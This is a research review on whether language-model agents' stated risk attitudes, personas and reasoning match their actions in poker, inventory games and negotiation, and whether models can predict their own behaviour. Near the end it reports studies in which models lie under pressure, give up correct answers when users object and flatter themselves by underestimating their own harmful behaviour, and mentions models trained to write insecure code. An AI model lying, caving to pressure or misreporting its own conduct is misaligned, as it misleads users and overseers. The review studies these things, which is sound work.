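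The missing test would be easy to run. Before the first hand, a researcher could tell each model the number of players and the stack sizes, ask it to predict what share of hands it will enter and raise, and then compare the prediction with its actual play. The gaps Rong and colleagues found mean there is something to predict. The useful benchmark would be the average VPIP of all the models, since a guess of "about 25%" will often be nearly right even if the model has no information about its own play.

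### Styles written into the prompt

Many prompts that assign a playing style name the actions as well as the attitude. *SAGE* (2026) used prompts to create opponents for Leduc Hold'em, a miniature poker game with only jacks, queens and kings. The prompt for the "nit", an extremely tight player, includes the lines "Only play Kings. Fold everything else." An agent that follows this prompt will play tight, which would show that the model can apply a rule about kings but not how the word "cautious" alone would affect its play.

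When a prompt names a style without spelling out the moves, a model may lack the skill to play it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told their models to play "game-theory-optimal" poker by default, meaning a balanced strategy that no opponent can exploit, and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. GPT-5.2 entered all but about one hand in 28, which is hard to reconcile with balance unless its opponents were folding far too often. In the earlier *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 Good Poker Players?* (2023), GPT-4 received a similar instruction and stayed close to the optimal strategy when it had to act early, but in late seats it played so loosely and aggressively that the paper compares it to a maniac.

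Outside poker, *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm* had models manage inventory with a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking profile, or with none. Risk-averse agents tended to maximise their stock. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking profiles made no significant difference compared with having no profile. This may be because the models already pursued profit by default.

Even the effect of the risk-averse profile may come more from instructions than from risk attitude. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, ran a similar experiment with the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order goods from the next firm up the chain. Orders take two or three periods to arrive, so small changes in customer demand can cause large swings at the factory. This is called the bullwhip effect, and it was largest with risk-averse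 agents and smallest with risk-neutral ones. But the researchers had defined risk aversion as over-ordering to avoid running out, so the agents may just have been following that instruction.

A large stock is also an imperfect sign of caution. In this version of the game, a spare unit costs 0.5 per period and a missing unit costs 1. Even a player who ignores risk and cares only about average cost should therefore keep a buffer, holding enough to meet demand about two-thirds of the time, because 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3.

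A persona seems to affect a model's choices more when the matching choice is obvious. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave models personas and checked whether their decisions showed a suitable level of risk aversion. The decisions mostly did in simple situations, but less so in complex economic tasks. This fits the contrast between the inventory agents and Okada and colleagues' foraging agents, which only had to pick a safer or a more dangerous location.

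### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested assigned attitudes with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to trade and how they wanted to bargain. Claude agents then negotiated for them in four parallel versions of an office marketplace. Some employees asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, and one wanted an agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first."

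The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for that reduced the difference to about $1. Their items were an estimated 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but a gap that large would often occur by chance (p = 0.43). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more for the same item, not less (p = 0.778).

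Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. Sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more for the same item than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less.

The evidence for that comparison is weaker than it sounds. An estimate of $0.56 with a p-value of 0.778 implies a standard error of about $2, and so a 95% confidence interval from roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more. That interval includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus. With a median price of $12, the data can't rule out that hard bargaining saved buyers a substantial amount, or that it cost them money.

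Prices also measure behaviour only indirectly. An agent could open with an insulting offer, concede slowly and still finish at the usual price because the other side refused to go further. Comparing opening offers and concessions would help show whether the instruction changed how the agents bargained, but Anthropic reports sales and prices instead. The agents were able to follow instructions about manner, though. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept up the persona in both its listings and its haggling.

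People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for tough bargaining may have differed from the rest in what they owned or wanted. Anthropic notes some tension between its findings and work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform.

### Prompts, examples and training compared

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tried several ways of assigning a risk attitude to the same six small models. They began with the Grable and Lytton scale, a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure people's tolerance for risk. The lowest possible score is 13, and higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The models took the test with neutral, aggressive and cautious prompts.

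Separately, the models chose between pairs of lotteries. The researchers fitted several utility formulas to these choices, including the CRRA family, and checked how often the best one predicted choices they had held back.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt | Lottery choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 82.7% |
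| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60.1% |

The questionnaire did not reveal how much the six models' lottery choices differed. With the neutral prompt, all six scored in its "average" category. But a formula matched nearly all of one model's lottery choices and did little better than a coin toss for another, and the best-fitting formulas had different shapes.

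The scale can also give a high risk score to a model that simply picks the option with the highest average payoff. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. These options are worth $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000 on average. The last one earns the highest risk score, but a player indifferent to risk would also pick it.

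The aggressive and cautious prompts moved every model's score in the intended direction, and the scores of the two models trained to follow instructions moved by far the most. Lottery choices were harder to change. Wang, Li and Chen gave a model up to 40 sample choices, all generated from a target risk attitude, and asked it to continue in the same way. More examples did not improve its agreement with the target on new lotteries.

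They take this to show that risk preferences are harder to steer than personality. However, an instruction such as "be cautious" states the attitude outright, whereas a model given 40 choices between lotteries has to infer it from the numbers, which is hard even for a statistician. The failure may be due more to the difficulty of that inference than to any resistance to changing the attitude.

Training succeeded where examples had failed. The team used two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to output the target choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the target choice *y* over the rejected one *ȳ*, by minimising

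$$-\log\sigma\!\left(b\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{0}(y)}-\log\frac{p(\bar y)}{p_{0}(\bar y)}\right]\right)$$

where *p* is the model's probability of an answer, *p*₀ is the probability before training, σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and *b* sets the strength of the training signal. With two possible answers, the bracket is how far training has shifted the log-odds towards the target. If the original model was undecided and the trained one picks the target 90% of the time, the bracket is ln 9, or about 2.2.

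The six targets included logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and a strong taste for risk (γ = −5). A player with γ = −5 would value the 50-50 gamble between 40 and 160 at about 143, although its average is only 100. After DPO, the models matched their targets on 85 to 98% of new lotteries. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched 92.2% at γ = 1 and 98.3% at γ = −5. A player who knew the target formula perfectly would have matched 94.3% and 99.9%, because the target choices were partly random.

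The trained risk attitude carried over fairly well from lotteries with two options to lotteries with four, where the DPO models matched their targets 71 to 94% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though, since a model that always took the highest average payoff would also agree with a mildly risk-averse target much of the time. Together with the results from Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuned copies of Llama, this is good evidence that training can give a model a definite risk attitude in choices between gambles.

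### From trained choices to self-description

If a model's self-reports track its behaviour, training that changes its choices should change its self-reports too. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. This rules out the possibility that the models were just repeating a description from their prompts.

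Wang, Li and Chen found a similar result with their DPO models, which were trained on choices between lotteries. On DOSPERT, the questionnaire about risky activities, the model trained to γ = −5 rated itself the most likely to take financial risks and rated risky activities as less dangerous than the other models did. Scores on the Grable and Lytton scale also reflected the trained attitudes, but some of its questions are themselves choices between gambles, so agreement there is less surprising.

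Bozoukov and colleagues also studied models trained to write insecure code and models trained to play Make Me Say, a game in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret word. In both cases, as with risk, adding a single vector to a model's activations was enough to produce self-descriptions that matched the trained behaviour.

These findings seem to conflict with the weak agreement that Kocielnik and colleagues found in the card game. But training towards γ = −5 makes a model's choices extreme and very consistent, which their seeds and personas probably didn't do. Models may have some access to their own risk attitudes, but too little to detect the modest differences between ordinary models or runs.

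Another explanation is that training on risky gambles makes the model more likely to give risky answers in general, including on questionnaires, without any self-knowledge. The DOSPERT results count somewhat against this, because the self-ratings changed mainly for financial risks and much less for health, recreation, ethics and social life. A general tendency towards risky answers should have raised them all. But the financial questions are also the most similar to the training data, so the same pattern would appear if the tendency weakened as the wording became less familiar. To distinguish this tendency from self-knowledge, a researcher could have the trained model make actual choices about health or sport and check whether they had stayed as cautious as its ratings imply.

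## Reasoning checked against the action, mainly in poker

A model's reasoning about a particular hand is easier to check than a general description of its playing style. The researcher knows the cards and the bets, and the model acts right after reasoning. Poker also involves some simple arithmetic, so if a model writes out the numbers behind its decision, the researcher can check whether they support that decision and whether the model then carries it out.

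### Equity and pot odds

A hand's equity is the share of the pot it would win on average if betting stopped and the dealer turned over the remaining cards. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player must pay 20 to stay in. Calling makes the pot 120, so a player with equity *e* gets back 120*e* on average for those 20 chips. Calling is better than folding if *e* exceeds a threshold that poker players call the pot odds:

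$$\text{pot odds}=\frac{\text{call}}{\text{pot}+\text{call}}=\frac{20}{120}\approx 0.167$$

With an equity of 0.42, calling gains 0.42 × 120 − 20 = 30.4 chips on average compared with folding. Calling a bet that is larger relative to the pot requires a higher equity. A player who must call 100 chips to win a pot of 200 needs an equity of at least 100/300, or 0.333.

This comparison ignores later bets and covers only calling and folding. Whether raising would be better than either depends on how the opponents would respond.

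### From reasoning to conclusion to action

A model's action may not match its reasoning, either because the model names a decision that doesn't follow from the reasoning or because it names one decision and carries out another. Wang (2026) measured these two mismatches separately in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands of Texas Hold'em at a table where the same model filled all four seats. Each player started every hand with 10,000 chips, or 1,000 big blinds. Each seat had a different prompt. The baseline prompt asked only for an action. The second asked the model to think step by step and then state its decision on a labelled line. The third told it to play in a tight-aggressive style, and the fourth gave it a rule based on equity and pot odds.

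To examine the reasoning more closely, Wang ran more games in which every player used a fifth prompt. The prompt required the model to write its estimated equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision on four labelled lines before acting. Haiku made 2,032 decisions in this format and DeepSeek made 2,036.

### Mismatches created by a parser

The models almost always did what they had just said they would do. The labelled decision differed from the action in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek and 1.8% for Gemini. Even if chance alone produced 60% agreement, Cohen's kappa would be above 0.95 for all three.

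Wang got very different results with a program that inferred the model's conclusion from its free text. The program reported mismatches in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. It searched for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the conclusion. If a model wrote "I should raise. Against a tighter player it would be best to call" and then raised, the program would record the conclusion as a call and count a mismatch, even though the model did what it had decided to do.

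The program also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Gemini's. It found a phrase it could read in only three of DeepSeek's answers, because DeepSeek returns its reasoning separately. Wang limits the criticism to this simple method and doesn't claim that other studies of unfaithful reasoning made the same mistake. Still, a mismatch rate of 20% or more means little until someone has read a sample of the mismatches.

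However, the low rates come from an easy test. The model writes its labelled decision just before the action, so it only has to repeat a word. A harder test would be, for example, whether the model follows a plan it stated before the flop after seeing new cards and bets.

### A call where the rule implied a raise

The link between the reasoning and the labelled decision was much weaker. In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. It then wrote out a rule to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Under that rule, Haiku should have raised with any equity above 0.217. It called instead, and wrote that its hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents" didn't justify raising.

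Wang also compared each decision with a reference action, calculated using the same rule but with equity estimated from 500 simulations. Haiku matched the reference in 62.1% of the 1,928 decisions with complete labels. The other 731 were errors, and Wang could classify 653 of them.

| Type of error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
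| Decision contradicted the stated numbers and rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku contradicted its stated rule in 11.3% of its fully labelled decisions, and DeepSeek did so in 3.1%. DeepSeek often stopped before writing the labels, so its figure excludes 38% of its responses. About a quarter of those missing responses would have to contain contradictions for DeepSeek to match Haiku's rate, which seems unlikely.

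In 217 of Haiku's 218 contradictions (99.5%), the rule implied a raise and the model called, checked or folded. Its stated equity averaged 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so these weren't small slips in close cases. Wang calls the pattern risk-averse and attributes it to hedging language that overrides the numbers.

A follow-up experiment tested this explanation. Two of the four seats received an extra instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats, and to raise whenever the rule required it, "even with a weak-looking hand". Contradictions fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Of the remaining contradictions, 96.4% were still passive.

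### Risk aversion or reasonable poker

Haiku did not come up with the rule. Wang calls it the agent's "own restated rule", but the prompt supplied it word for word and told the model to copy it. A contradiction therefore shows that Haiku departed from an instruction, not necessarily from its own reasoning. In the logged hand, the explanation in Haiku's own words agreed with the call, and anyone who read it would have predicted a call. (Haiku wrote that explanation after the decision, however, so it may be a justification rather than a cause.)

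Wang's rule is also a poor guide to when to raise. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a professional's checklist that includes the hands each player could hold, which player the shared cards favour, the size of the bet and the opponent's likely response. The rule uses none of these factors, and Wang describes it as a simple heuristic rather than an optimal strategy.

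In the earlier example, the pot is 100 chips, with 20 to call and an equity of 0.42. Against a single opponent, calling is worth 30.4 chips on average. If the player puts in 80 chips instead of 20 and the opponent matches the extra 60, the pot grows by another 120 chips. The player puts in 60 of those and wins back 50.4 on average, so raising is worth 20.8 chips, 9.6 less than calling.

For the raise to do as well as the call, the opponent would have to fold about 12% of the time. If the opponent matches the raise only with good hands, and the player's equity drops to 0.30, the figure rises to about 36%. But with two opponents who would match the raise whatever their cards, raising would gain 15.6 chips more than calling. Equity and pot odds alone can't distinguish these situations, so Haiku's call may have been a mistake or good poker.

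The rule works worst when there is no bet to match. The pot odds are then zero, so the rule implies a bet with any equity above 0.05, which is nearly every hand. Checking a weak hand would therefore count as a passive error, though most players would consider it sensible. Wang includes checks among the passive errors but doesn't report how many of the 217 were checks. The average margin of 0.19 would be consistent with a substantial number, since an average hand against three opponents has an equity of 0.25, which is 0.20 above the threshold.

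The rule also allows more passive errors than aggressive ones, because a player who should raise can't err by being too aggressive. Suppose the rule implies a raise in 900 of 1,000 decisions and a model departs from it at random 10% of the time. The model will make about 90 passive errors and at most 10 aggressive ones, even with no preference for passive play. For chance alone to produce 217 passive errors out of 218, the rule would have to imply a raise almost every time. The rule's asymmetry may therefore explain part of the imbalance, but probably not all of it.

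These results depend partly on whether the reference policy is correct. Wang also argues that they don't, because they compare the model with its own statements. But Wang looked for contradictions only among decisions that differed from the reference, so the count would miss an aggressive contradiction that matched it.

Even if Haiku does lean towards passive play, risk aversion in the economic sense is a doubtful explanation. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), a player with 10,000 chips would give up only about 0.2 chips to avoid a 50-50 gamble that wins or loses 60. A player would need a very large γ to turn down a clearly profitable raise at those stakes. Caution remains possible, since people do sometimes avoid small gambles. But a belief that raising was bad poker would produce the same behaviour.

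The mechanical instruction shows that Haiku could follow the rule more closely, which is evidence against a simple inability to compare two numbers. But the instruction directly ordered Haiku to raise, so the extra raises don't show whether it had been timid or had disagreed with the rule. Comparing the chips won by the two pairs of seats would help show whether following the rule improved its play, although 150 hands would give a very noisy result. The data support little more than the claim that Haiku was passive relative to the rule.

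### A persona that changed more than the score

Wang also suggests that the tight-aggressive persona barely changed behaviour. Haiku's decisions matched the reference 55.5% of the time with the persona and 53.1% with the baseline prompt. The paper's text gives this difference as less than one percentage point, but its figures show 2.4. The differences for Gemini and DeepSeek were 4.5 and 3.6 points, and each of the three could easily be due to chance.

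But agreement with this rule is a bad measure of tight-aggressive play, because tight-aggressive players fold weak hands early and the rule often implies raising with them. The number of decisions supports a different conclusion.

| Decisions made in 200 hands | Baseline | Tight-aggressive persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 343 | 265 | −23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 558 | 386 | −31% |
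| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 406 | 254 | −37% |

All seats played the same number of hands, so the persona players made fewer decisions because they left hands earlier or ended them sooner. Both fit the assigned style. The persona probably affected play considerably, in a way the agreement score couldn't detect. Entry and raise rates, like those in the previous section, would test this directly.

The prompt that supplied a rule has a similar problem. It told models only to "call or raise" when equity exceeded the pot odds, so a model that called with an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167 was obeying the prompt, but Wang's reference counted the call as an error. Wang's conclusion that giving models the rule doesn't reliably help is based on agreement with this reference, which was 54.6% for Haiku, 49.3% for Gemini and 59.9% for DeepSeek under this prompt.

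### Consistency scored by another model

Dai and colleagues describe a "knowing–doing gap", in which a model reasons well but then acts differently. They sampled 20 reasoning traces from each of five models playing Leduc Hold'em and Limit Texas Hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes. GPT-4.1-mini scored each trace from 0 to 2 on whether it relied on sound principles, whether its facts were right, and whether the reasoning implied the action.

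The average consistency score in Leduc ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.87 for GPT-4.1-mini. In the Texas version it ranged from 1.60 to 1.88. A trace that argued for several actions received a 1, so these averages are not mismatch rates. If *s* is the average score, the share of outright contradictions can't exceed (2 − *s*)/2, which in Leduc is 23.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper refers to an appendix for the actual proportions, but the appendix doesn't give them.

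The low end of this range may still reflect a real weakness in small models, but Dai and colleagues did little to show that the judge could spot contradictions. They validated it on 20 professional-style traces curated with GPT-5, all of which received perfect scores, which shows only that it scores good traces highly. A second judge, GPT-5, gave similar average scores to one set of traces, but those scores were also nearly perfect.

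The paper's main example also doesn't match its description. The text describes Qwen2.5-3B as concluding that it should fold a two and a ten, then raising. In the printed trace, the model calls the hand "decent", concludes that a raise is best and raises. The reasoning is bad, since it describes two cards of different suits as suited, but the action follows from it.

One trace from GPT-4o contains a contradiction. Holding a king and a ten, the model wrote that the hand was playable, then that it was too weak to continue, then that the best decision was to call, but it folded. The hand had an equity of about 60%, and calling would have cost one chip with three already in the pot, so the pot odds were only 0.25. An observer going by the stated conclusion would have predicted a call, but might have predicted the fold by giving more weight to the preceding sentences.

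Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to consult a solver, a program that calculates near-optimal poker strategy, before acting. The solver returned a recommended action, along with the equity and the likely hands of both players. In Leduc, the model's consistency score rose from 1.68 to 1.91 and its factual score from 0.86 to 1.95. It lost 3 chips over 100 games against a near-optimal program, compared with 68.5 before training.

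Without the reward for choosing the solver's action, the model's reasoning traces still scored 1.89 for sound principles, but consistency fell to 1.45 and the model lost 54.5 chips against the same program. Professional-sounding reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether the action will match it. Even the fully trained model sometimes gave the solver the wrong cards or didn't follow its recommendation.

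High consistency doesn't show that the reasoning produced the action, either. For the initial training examples, the solver chose each action first, and GPT-5-mini then wrote an explanation for it. A model trained on such examples might also settle on an action before writing reasons to fit it.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) predicts moves in a board game directly from models' reasoning traces, so it needs no judge. The researchers extracted every sequence of moves that a model had considered and scored the final positions. They then worked backwards, assuming that the model would pick its best option and the opponent would pick the worst one for the model. For comparison, a second predictor ignored the trace and scored each available move directly. Poker studies could usefully copy this comparison, because it shows how much the trace adds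 to what an observer could work out from the position alone. The paper concludes that the models' planning is short-sighted. If so, the parts of a trace about distant moves may add little to a prediction of the next one.

### Using an explanation to predict a different case

A researcher could apply Mayne and colleagues' test to Haiku's call by checking whether its explanation predicts what it does in a slightly different hand. The explanation compared an equity of 42% with the 16.7% needed to call. The researcher could keep the cards the same and increase the amount needed to call until the required equity exceeded 42%, at which point the explanation predicts a fold. If Haiku still called, the comparison with the pot odds probably did not determine its choice.

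Mayne and colleagues ran the original tests on questions rather than games, and how much explanations helped predict the models' answers depended heavily on the subject. Explanations produced 42.8% of the possible improvement on diabetes cases and only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Random variation in the models' answers explained only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, explanations achieved 35.6% of the possible improvement, while a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have achieved 77.8%. That upper limit could be much lower in poker, where good players deliberately randomise.

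An explanation written after the answer may help predict a model's answers as much as the reasoning before it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, judges predicted a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Reasoning traces raised a weaker judge's accuracy by 0.302, and explanations written afterwards raised it by 0.315. For a stronger judge, the gains were 0.149 and 0.156. The stronger judge benefited less because it could predict more of the answers without help.

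Part of these gains may come from a greater willingness to guess. Without an explanation, the weaker judge scored 0.405 on one type of question, worse than tossing a coin. The judges could decline to predict, and doing so was probably scored as a failure. If so, an explanation that only made a judge more confident would appear to make it more accurate.

Researchers can also train models to write more predictive reasoning. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded reasoning that helped a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. Some questions contained a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and the altered version removed it. Training raised a score for detecting the cue's influence by 35 points. For more varied alterations, such as asking about a different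 entity or reversing the question, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points.

The varied alterations are closer to poker, where the next hand may differ in cards, bets and opponents all at once. But Hase and Potts chose varied cases where the predictor and the model disagreed about the right answer. These cases are harder than average, so the small gain doesn't mean that explanations would help as little with ordinary hands.

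### Models predicting their own behaviour

Researchers could also ask a model to predict its own choice before it reasons or acts. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes such a test using ethical dilemmas. The model gives its immediate probabilities for two actions and, in a separate prompt, predicts the probabilities it would give after reasoning step by step. In poker, a researcher could ask for the same two forecasts, then have the model reason through the hand many times and check which forecast was closer to its choices. If the forecast of its reasoned choice were no closer than the immediate answer, the test would give no evidence that the model can predict how reasoning changes its choice.

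Earlier work suggests that language models have a limited ability to predict their own choices. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 did somewhat well at predicting their own outputs. But when two decision rules applied equally well, every model tested was barely better than chance at predicting which one it would use. Asking a model whether it will follow the pot odds or its impression of the hand may therefore be a poor way to predict its play.

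The largest test so far concerns how often models do something, not what they do in a single case. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine behavioural evaluations, including ones for lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They asked models to predict how often they would show each behaviour under different conditions, such as different school subjects, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar also made predictions that required no self-knowledge.

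| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
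| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking the model about itself did not improve the predictions, although seeing the questions did. Its answers seem to come from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. The self-predictions were also flattering, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower than those of AI agents in general. Larger models didn't predict their own behaviour detectably better, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

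General knowledge of how models behave predicts a model's behaviour well when models behave alike, but poker styles differ a good deal between models. The closest comparison is with the two evaluations of whether agents follow company policies, where behaviour was among the most specific to each model. After seeing the questions, models predicted their own rates with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 when asked about agents in general. That could indicate some self-knowledge, but other models' predictions about themselves predicted a given model's rates about as well or better, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21.

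Training can help models predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had more success with predictions about a specific response. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. They turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Models trained on these questions also improved on new kinds of prompts. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results.

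The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their own states. The difference between a single response and a long-run rate may explain some of the disagreement. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model processing one prompt already represents something about its answer to that prompt, but not how often it would act a certain way across many situations. If they are right, a model playing poker should be better at predicting its move in the current hand than the share of hands it will play.

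## Beliefs, reasoning and the moment of decision

In many games, a player has to choose a move based on a guess about what the others hold or will do next. Researchers can ask a model for its guess, predict that it will play the best response to that guess, and check whether it does. The prediction also requires an assumption about the model's attitude to risk, and most researchers assume that the model is risk neutral.

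### From a belief to a best response

Suppose option A pays 6 points if the opponent cooperates and 2 if it doesn't, while option B pays 4 either way. A player who puts the chance of cooperation at 0.7 expects 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points from A. A player who cares only about the average will therefore take A. But a player with CRRA utility and γ = 2 gets a satisfaction of −1/*x* from *x* points, so to this player A is worth only as much as a sure

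$$\left(\frac{0.7}{6}+\frac{0.3}{2}\right)^{-1}=3.75$$

points. It will take B.

A risk-neutral player chooses A whenever it puts the chance of cooperation above 0.5, while the player with γ = 2 does so only above 0.75. If a player states a belief between those two numbers and chooses B, it could be making a mistake or avoiding risk. For example, choosing B after stating a belief of 0.7 is consistent with any γ above about 1.56.

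In some games, a player's attitude to risk should not affect their choice. If one option pays more whatever the opponent does, every player should take it, however cautious. Risk attitudes also shouldn't matter when a game can end only in a win or a loss, because every player should then pick the move with the best chance of winning.

### Two ways to measure a belief

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. In repeated matrix games, two players each pick action A or B, and a table gives the points for every combination. The opponent picks at random with fixed probabilities, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds. In a simplified poker game, three players each get one card from a deck of 20. In The Chameleon, four players give one-word clues to a secret word, but one of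 them doesn't know the word and tries to blend in.

The researchers measured beliefs with verbal and internal probes. A verbal probe asks the model about a hidden fact, for example how likely the opponent is to play A. An internal probe is a linear formula that the researchers train to predict the same fact from the model's activations just before the model chooses. The internal probes were more accurate than the verbal ones for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder internal probe.

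A model's activations can contain more accurate information than the model reports. The comparison favours the probes that read those activations, because they were trained on many games with the correct answers supplied, while the models got no practice in reporting. Sobotka and colleagues also trained a linear formula on the visible facts of the game, without using the model. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves. For facts that require more inference, such as which of two types the opponent is, the formula did no better than chance, so the model had done some of that inference itself.

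### What the models lost by not acting on their beliefs

In the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' expected payoffs with what the models would have earned by best responding to their own internal beliefs. Best responding would have earned more in about 95% of games. This figure makes the models' choices look worse than they were, because the expected payoffs weighted each action by the probability the model gave it. A model that gave the best action a 90% chance would still earn slightly less than the best response in every game.

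Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, which is what a player would achieve by picking the better action about two-thirds of the time. Acting on its internal belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The same pattern held for stated beliefs.

Llama's score is too low for risk aversion to be the main explanation, although the study measures average points and doesn't estimate risk attitudes. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, so in half of the games one action should give more points whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, B gives 9.6 or 7.9 and A gives 4.2 or 4.4. A risk-averse player would get all of those games right and so cover more than half of the distance, unless it did worse than random in the rest. Llama covered only 34.4%.

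A preference for the letter A explains part of the shortfall. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response, but B's probability was lower and varied widely when B was best. The preference for A persisted even when the researchers listed B first, so it wasn't a bias towards the first option. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias and strongly affected the models' choices, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

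A model can also choose well when probes cannot reliably recover its belief. In one version of the matrix games, the model had to infer the opponent's type from two payoff tables. The probes recovered the type poorly, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have reacted directly to the opponent's past moves and the payoffs, without working out the type. In that case, an observer who relied on the model's belief about the type would have predicted its moves badly.

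### A newer model and a third action

GPT-5.4 mini did much better in the two-action games. Best responses to its own stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%. (These are shares of trials, so they don't show how many points the model lost.)

Only a small part of the rise comes from the third action giving a model another way to go wrong. A model that guessed at random in 17% of games and chose correctly in the rest would miss the best response in 8.5% of two-action games and 11.3% of three-action games. The larger game also involves harder arithmetic, and it leaves more room for risk aversion, because with random payoffs and three actions on each side, only one game in nine has an action that is best against everything the opponent might do. The 28.1% could therefore include some cautious choices that the study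 counts as failures.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly lost the bias towards particular letters. Sonnet's reasoning traces contain beliefs about the opponent. This fits the finding that writing a belief into the prompt weakens the bias.

### Matching a belief by chance

*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) checked models' moves against their stated beliefs in five small card and board games. It used three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. At each decision, the model chose a move and then, in a separate call that didn't show the move, gave its probabilities for what the opponent was hiding.

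The models gave between 39% and 53% of their probability to a best response. Choosing moves at random would have given 36% to 38%, because several moves often tie for best and some games offer few moves. The models' agreement was between 0.05 and 0.24 after correcting for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa.

Some of that agreement is accidental. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, OLMo made the same move whatever card it held, and a fixed move will sometimes match the best response. In games where a model's moves mostly depended on the situation, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo. Play was fixed partly because the model's most likely answer was always used. When answers were chosen with a little randomness, the number of match-ups with completely fixed play fell from 16 to 5 out of 46, while overall agreement hardly changed.

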